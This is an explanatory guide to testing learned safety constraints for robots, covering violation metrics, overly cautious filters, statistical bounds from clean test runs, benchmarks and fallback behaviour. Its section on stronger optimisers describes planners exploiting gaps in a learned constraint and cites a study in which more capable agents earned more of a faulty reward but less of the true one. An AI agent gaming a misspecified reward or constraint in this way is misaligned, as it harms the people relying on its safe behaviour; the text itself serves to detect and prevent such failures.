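Running the source policy unchanged on the target shows whether the target is different enough to test transfer. If the policy does well, the target is probably too similar to the source. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes an example in which a copied policy behaves almost meaninglessly in a new environment.

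Running the planner with the true constraint shows how much of the remaining error comes from sources other than the learned constraint. In the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, a planner with an exact map of the obstacles still violated the constraint on 6.0% of steps in a zigzag maze, because the robot cut corners while following the route. With the learned constraint, the rate was 9.3%, only 3.3 percentage points higher. In a maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, the planner had no violations with the exact map and violated the constraint on 8.0% of steps with the learned one, so the full 8.0% is additional error.

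### What to measure

- **Violation rate:** the share of runs, or of steps, that break the true constraint. If 10 of 100 runs each contain one bad step out of 200, the rate is 10% of runs but only 0.05% of steps.
- **Severity:** how far each violation goes, for example how deep the robot enters a forbidden area.
- **Relative success:** the share of tasks the robot completes safely, divided by the share it completes under the true constraint.
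- **Unsafe states wrongly allowed:** the share of truly unsafe states that the learned constraint permits.
- **Safe states wrongly forbidden:** the share of truly safe states that it rules out.
- **Feasibility:** whether any policy can complete the task under the constraint. In a small environment, a planner can check this by searching the permitted states for a route.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) recommends reporting the violation rate together with the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions. The overlap, which is the shared area divided by the combined area, doesn't distinguish forbidden states marked safe from safe states marked forbidden. Suppose the true region has 100 cells. A constraint that marks only 50 of them has an overlap of 50/100, and one that marks all 100 plus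 100 safe cells has an overlap of 100/200. Both score 0.5, but the first causes collisions and the second causes detours, so it is better to report the two errors separately.

### The robot that never moves

The numbers in this table are invented. Constraint B forbids nearly everything, so the robot stays where it is.

| Constraint | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed safely | Relative success | Unsafe states allowed | Safe states forbidden |
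|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| True | 1% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, A | 3% | 81% | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Learned, B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Constraint B has the best violation rate, better even than the true constraint's, but it is useless.

This also happens in experiments. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared safety filters that encode camera images in different ways. They simulated a ball that a planner steers through a maze with a block at a random position. The filter brakes the ball when it classifies the planned action as unsafe.

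| Filter | Hit a wall or the block | Stopped before the goal | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0% | 72% |
| Exact positions from the simulator | 3% | 22% | 74% |
| Planner's own encoding | 4% | 61% | 39% |
| One encoding trained for planning and safety | 1% | 68% | 32% |
| Separate encoding trained only for safety | 7% | 22% | 72% |

The collision figures cover all 150 runs, and the other figures cover the 109 runs in which the block did not cut off the goal. The filter with one encoding for planning and safety had the fewest collisions, fewer even than the filter with exact positions, but it stopped the ball before the goal in most runs, so collisions alone are not enough to judge it.

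A filter that lets through few unsafe actions overall can still let through many that involve a particular hazard. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it let through about 2% of unsafe actions. But the filter that used the planner's own encoding let through 15% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block. To find out why, they built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and unsafe in the other. This filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, which means its encoding had lost the information about the block. The filter that used the separate safety encoding classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

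### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a policy violates the constraint with probability p in each run. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
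| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' real robot arm, which moved a cup safely in all five runs. One violation in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The runs must be independent, and it is easy to get this wrong. Suppose a robot completes 30 clean runs in each of ten buildings. If success depends mainly on the building, these runs are closer to ten observations than to 300, and the upper bound for a new building is 26%. The navigation tests in *ILCL* produced 100,000 trajectories for each of two constraints, but each set came from only ten learned formulas and ten new environments.

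The bound applies only to the conditions from which the test runs were drawn. If all 30,000 clean runs took place on dry floors, it doesn't cover wet ones. It also holds only if nobody used the test runs to improve the constraint. An engineer who finds a violation and adjusts a threshold has to start counting again with new runs. Mootz and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing all models and settings before they generated their last 1,000 recordings, which were for setting the thresholds and testing.

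### Stronger optimisers find the gaps

A new optimiser changes the behaviour being tested even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a learned constraint wrongly allows a shortcut through a dangerous area, and the shortcut earns more reward than any other route. A random plan has a 0.1% chance of using the shortcut, but a planner that compares many random plans and picks the one with the highest reward will choose the shortcut whenever one of the plans contains it.

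| Plans compared per run | Chance of taking the unsafe shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The weakest planner would have about a three in four chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If the strongest planner then replaced it under the same constraint, almost every run would include a violation.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a similar effect with faulty rewards. They varied the agents' model size, training time, action precision and observation noise in four environments. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward but less of the true one. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability.

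A direct test would freeze a learned constraint and vary only the strength of the optimiser. The available evidence is less direct. Peng and Billard tracked the method of Anwar and colleagues as it learned to avoid an obstacle. By round 18, the network had marked most of the forbidden area. By round 26, the policy behaved much like the demonstrator, but after further training the network no longer marked part of that area. By round 30, the policy had moved into this gap.

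The 2% in the experiment by Mootz and colleagues is also limited, because it applies only to unsafe actions like the random ones in the recordings. A planner selects its actions, so it may choose the wrongly accepted ones more often. The researchers leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.

A badly tuned optimiser can also make a good constraint look bad. Anwar and colleagues reported that their method earned more reward than a simpler classifier. When Peng and Billard reran the original code on a simulated two-legged robot, the two learned constraints overlapped equally well with the true one. The classifier output 0.5 for states that both the expert and the policy visited, so even safe behaviour incurred a cost. Because the cost limit was zero, the weight λ kept rising until the penalty outweighed the reward. When Peng and Billard counted only outputs below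 0.2 as unsafe, the difference in reward disappeared.

It therefore makes sense to test a constraint with the strongest optimiser that will be used with it, and to repeat the test whenever someone replaces the optimiser. A tester can also look directly for gaps in the constraint by training a policy that obeys it and earns reward only for reaching states that are actually unsafe.

### The standard benchmark

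Many researchers use the benchmark of Liu and colleagues or environments derived from it.

| Environment | True constraint |
|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker robots | x at least −3 |
| Pendulum on a cart | x at least −0.015 |
| Swimmer robot | x at most 0.5 |
| Motorway, speed | at most 40 m/s |
| Motorway, distance to other cars | at least 20 m |

The motorway environment contains 3,041 scenes from recordings of German traffic. The program controls one car, while the others follow their recorded paths and can't react to it. Nobody knows exactly which constraints the human drivers followed, so the researchers gave an agent the constraint, trained it, and recorded its behaviour as the demonstrations. They scored each learning method by its violation rate and by the reward it earned without violating the constraint.

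The benchmark is difficult even without transfer. The best of four methods violated the constraint in 39% of runs with the pendulum and 42% with the swimmer. On the motorway, the method with the lowest violation rates (14% for speed and 19% for distance) earned by far the least reward, because its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did.

The motorway limits are not recommendations for safe driving. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, the usual two-second rule requires a gap of 60 m. The researchers tried this limit, but an agent given it often drove off the road to keep the distance. They also rejected a speed limit of 35 m/s, because many cars already exceeded it at the start of a scene. These trials show why it is important to test the true constraint first. If even an agent given the true constraint fails, the test provides little evidence about the learned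 one.

### What "x at least −3" cannot test

A single number can describe a limit on one coordinate. When Zhang and colleagues gave their program the form of the constraint, it recovered −2.98 for Half-Cheetah from one demonstration. The same approach gave −2.05 for Ant, so even this task is not trivial. Success shows only that a program can place a straight boundary, not whether it can learn a curved boundary, a distance that depends on speed, an obstacle that moves or a rule about the order of events.

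The benchmark also tests each constraint in the same setting where the program learned it, so a program can match the expert even with the wrong constraint. This happened on four small grids that Liu and colleagues included to check for it. Most methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the learned constraints differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. Testing with a new goal could expose these errors.

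The same robots could serve for a transfer test: a tester would freeze the learned constraint, move the wall and train a new policy.

Newer environments cover more kinds of constraint but fill only some of these gaps. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists versions of the robots with limits on walking speed, thigh angle or leg rotation speed, but each is still a fixed limit on one measurement. The mazes of Zhang and colleagues add obstacles of different shapes, but again without any transfer. *SafeManip* has rules about the order of events, which could serve as the true constraints in a transfer test.

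*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) still reports a shortage of dedicated safety benchmarks for robot arms. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that researchers have hardly studied how learned constraints generalise to real-world control.

### From symptom to cause

How a test fails often indicates which part is wrong. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) describes a simulated robot that has to go around a forbidden disk. When the distances to the disk were noisy, the robot stopped short of the goal because it detected dangers that did not exist. It also stopped short when the network that estimated the distances had been trained on only half of the area. When the distances were exact but the planner misjudged the robot's speed, the robot planned a safe path but cut into the disk in three of five trials.

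Gaps in training data can also make a constraint look overly cautious. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a filter trained on recordings without right turns classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails even under the true constraint | Weak optimiser or impossible task | Repair the test before judging the learned constraint |
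| The robot stops short or takes long detours | Safe states wrongly forbidden | Map these states and compare them with the source data |
| No policy can complete the task | The constraint closes every route | Find the prohibition that blocks the route and ask for a demonstration there |
| The plan is safe but the movement is not | Wrong model of the dynamics | Compare predicted and actual next states |
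| Violations begin when the robot can no longer stop | Constraint learned on a more agile machine | Measure the stopping distance and look further ahead |
| Violations begin when the new task pays more | Penalty too small | Replace the penalty with a limit on cost |
| The robot avoids places where objects used to be | Constraint stored as coordinates | Move one object and see whether the forbidden area follows |
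| One kind of hazard gets through | Missing feature or lossy image encoding | Compare pairs of scenes that differ only in that hazard |
| Violations appear after a change of planner | Unsafe states wrongly allowed | Train a policy to search for them |

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table gives only a starting point. For example, a robot may also stop short because it has never seen the manoeuvre that would get it out of danger.

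### When the target lies outside the test

The test record should state the conditions it covers, such as slopes of up to 10 degrees, dry floors and a particular set of objects. A monitor can then compare each measurement with those conditions while the robot is working. When a measurement falls outside them, the robot should switch to a simpler, separately tested behaviour, such as slowing down, stopping, returning along a known route or calling a person.

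The learned constraint can't be relied on to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a learned model that, in one such situation, predicted that the robot would jump from danger to a safe place. A filter based on this prediction would not intervene.

One remedy is to check the model's predictions against later observations. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This helps when conditions worsen gradually, but the first large error may come too late to prevent harm.

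The fallback has to be safe too. Mootz and colleagues used braking as the fallback, and in all 2,500 simulations they checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. If those simulations were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.12%. But stopping is not safe everywhere. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight.

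The robot also has to start the fallback while there is still time for it to work. The car with weak brakes needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a monitor that first detects an unfamiliar obstacle 10 m ahead triggers the fallback too late. Wherever detection range is that short, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within it.
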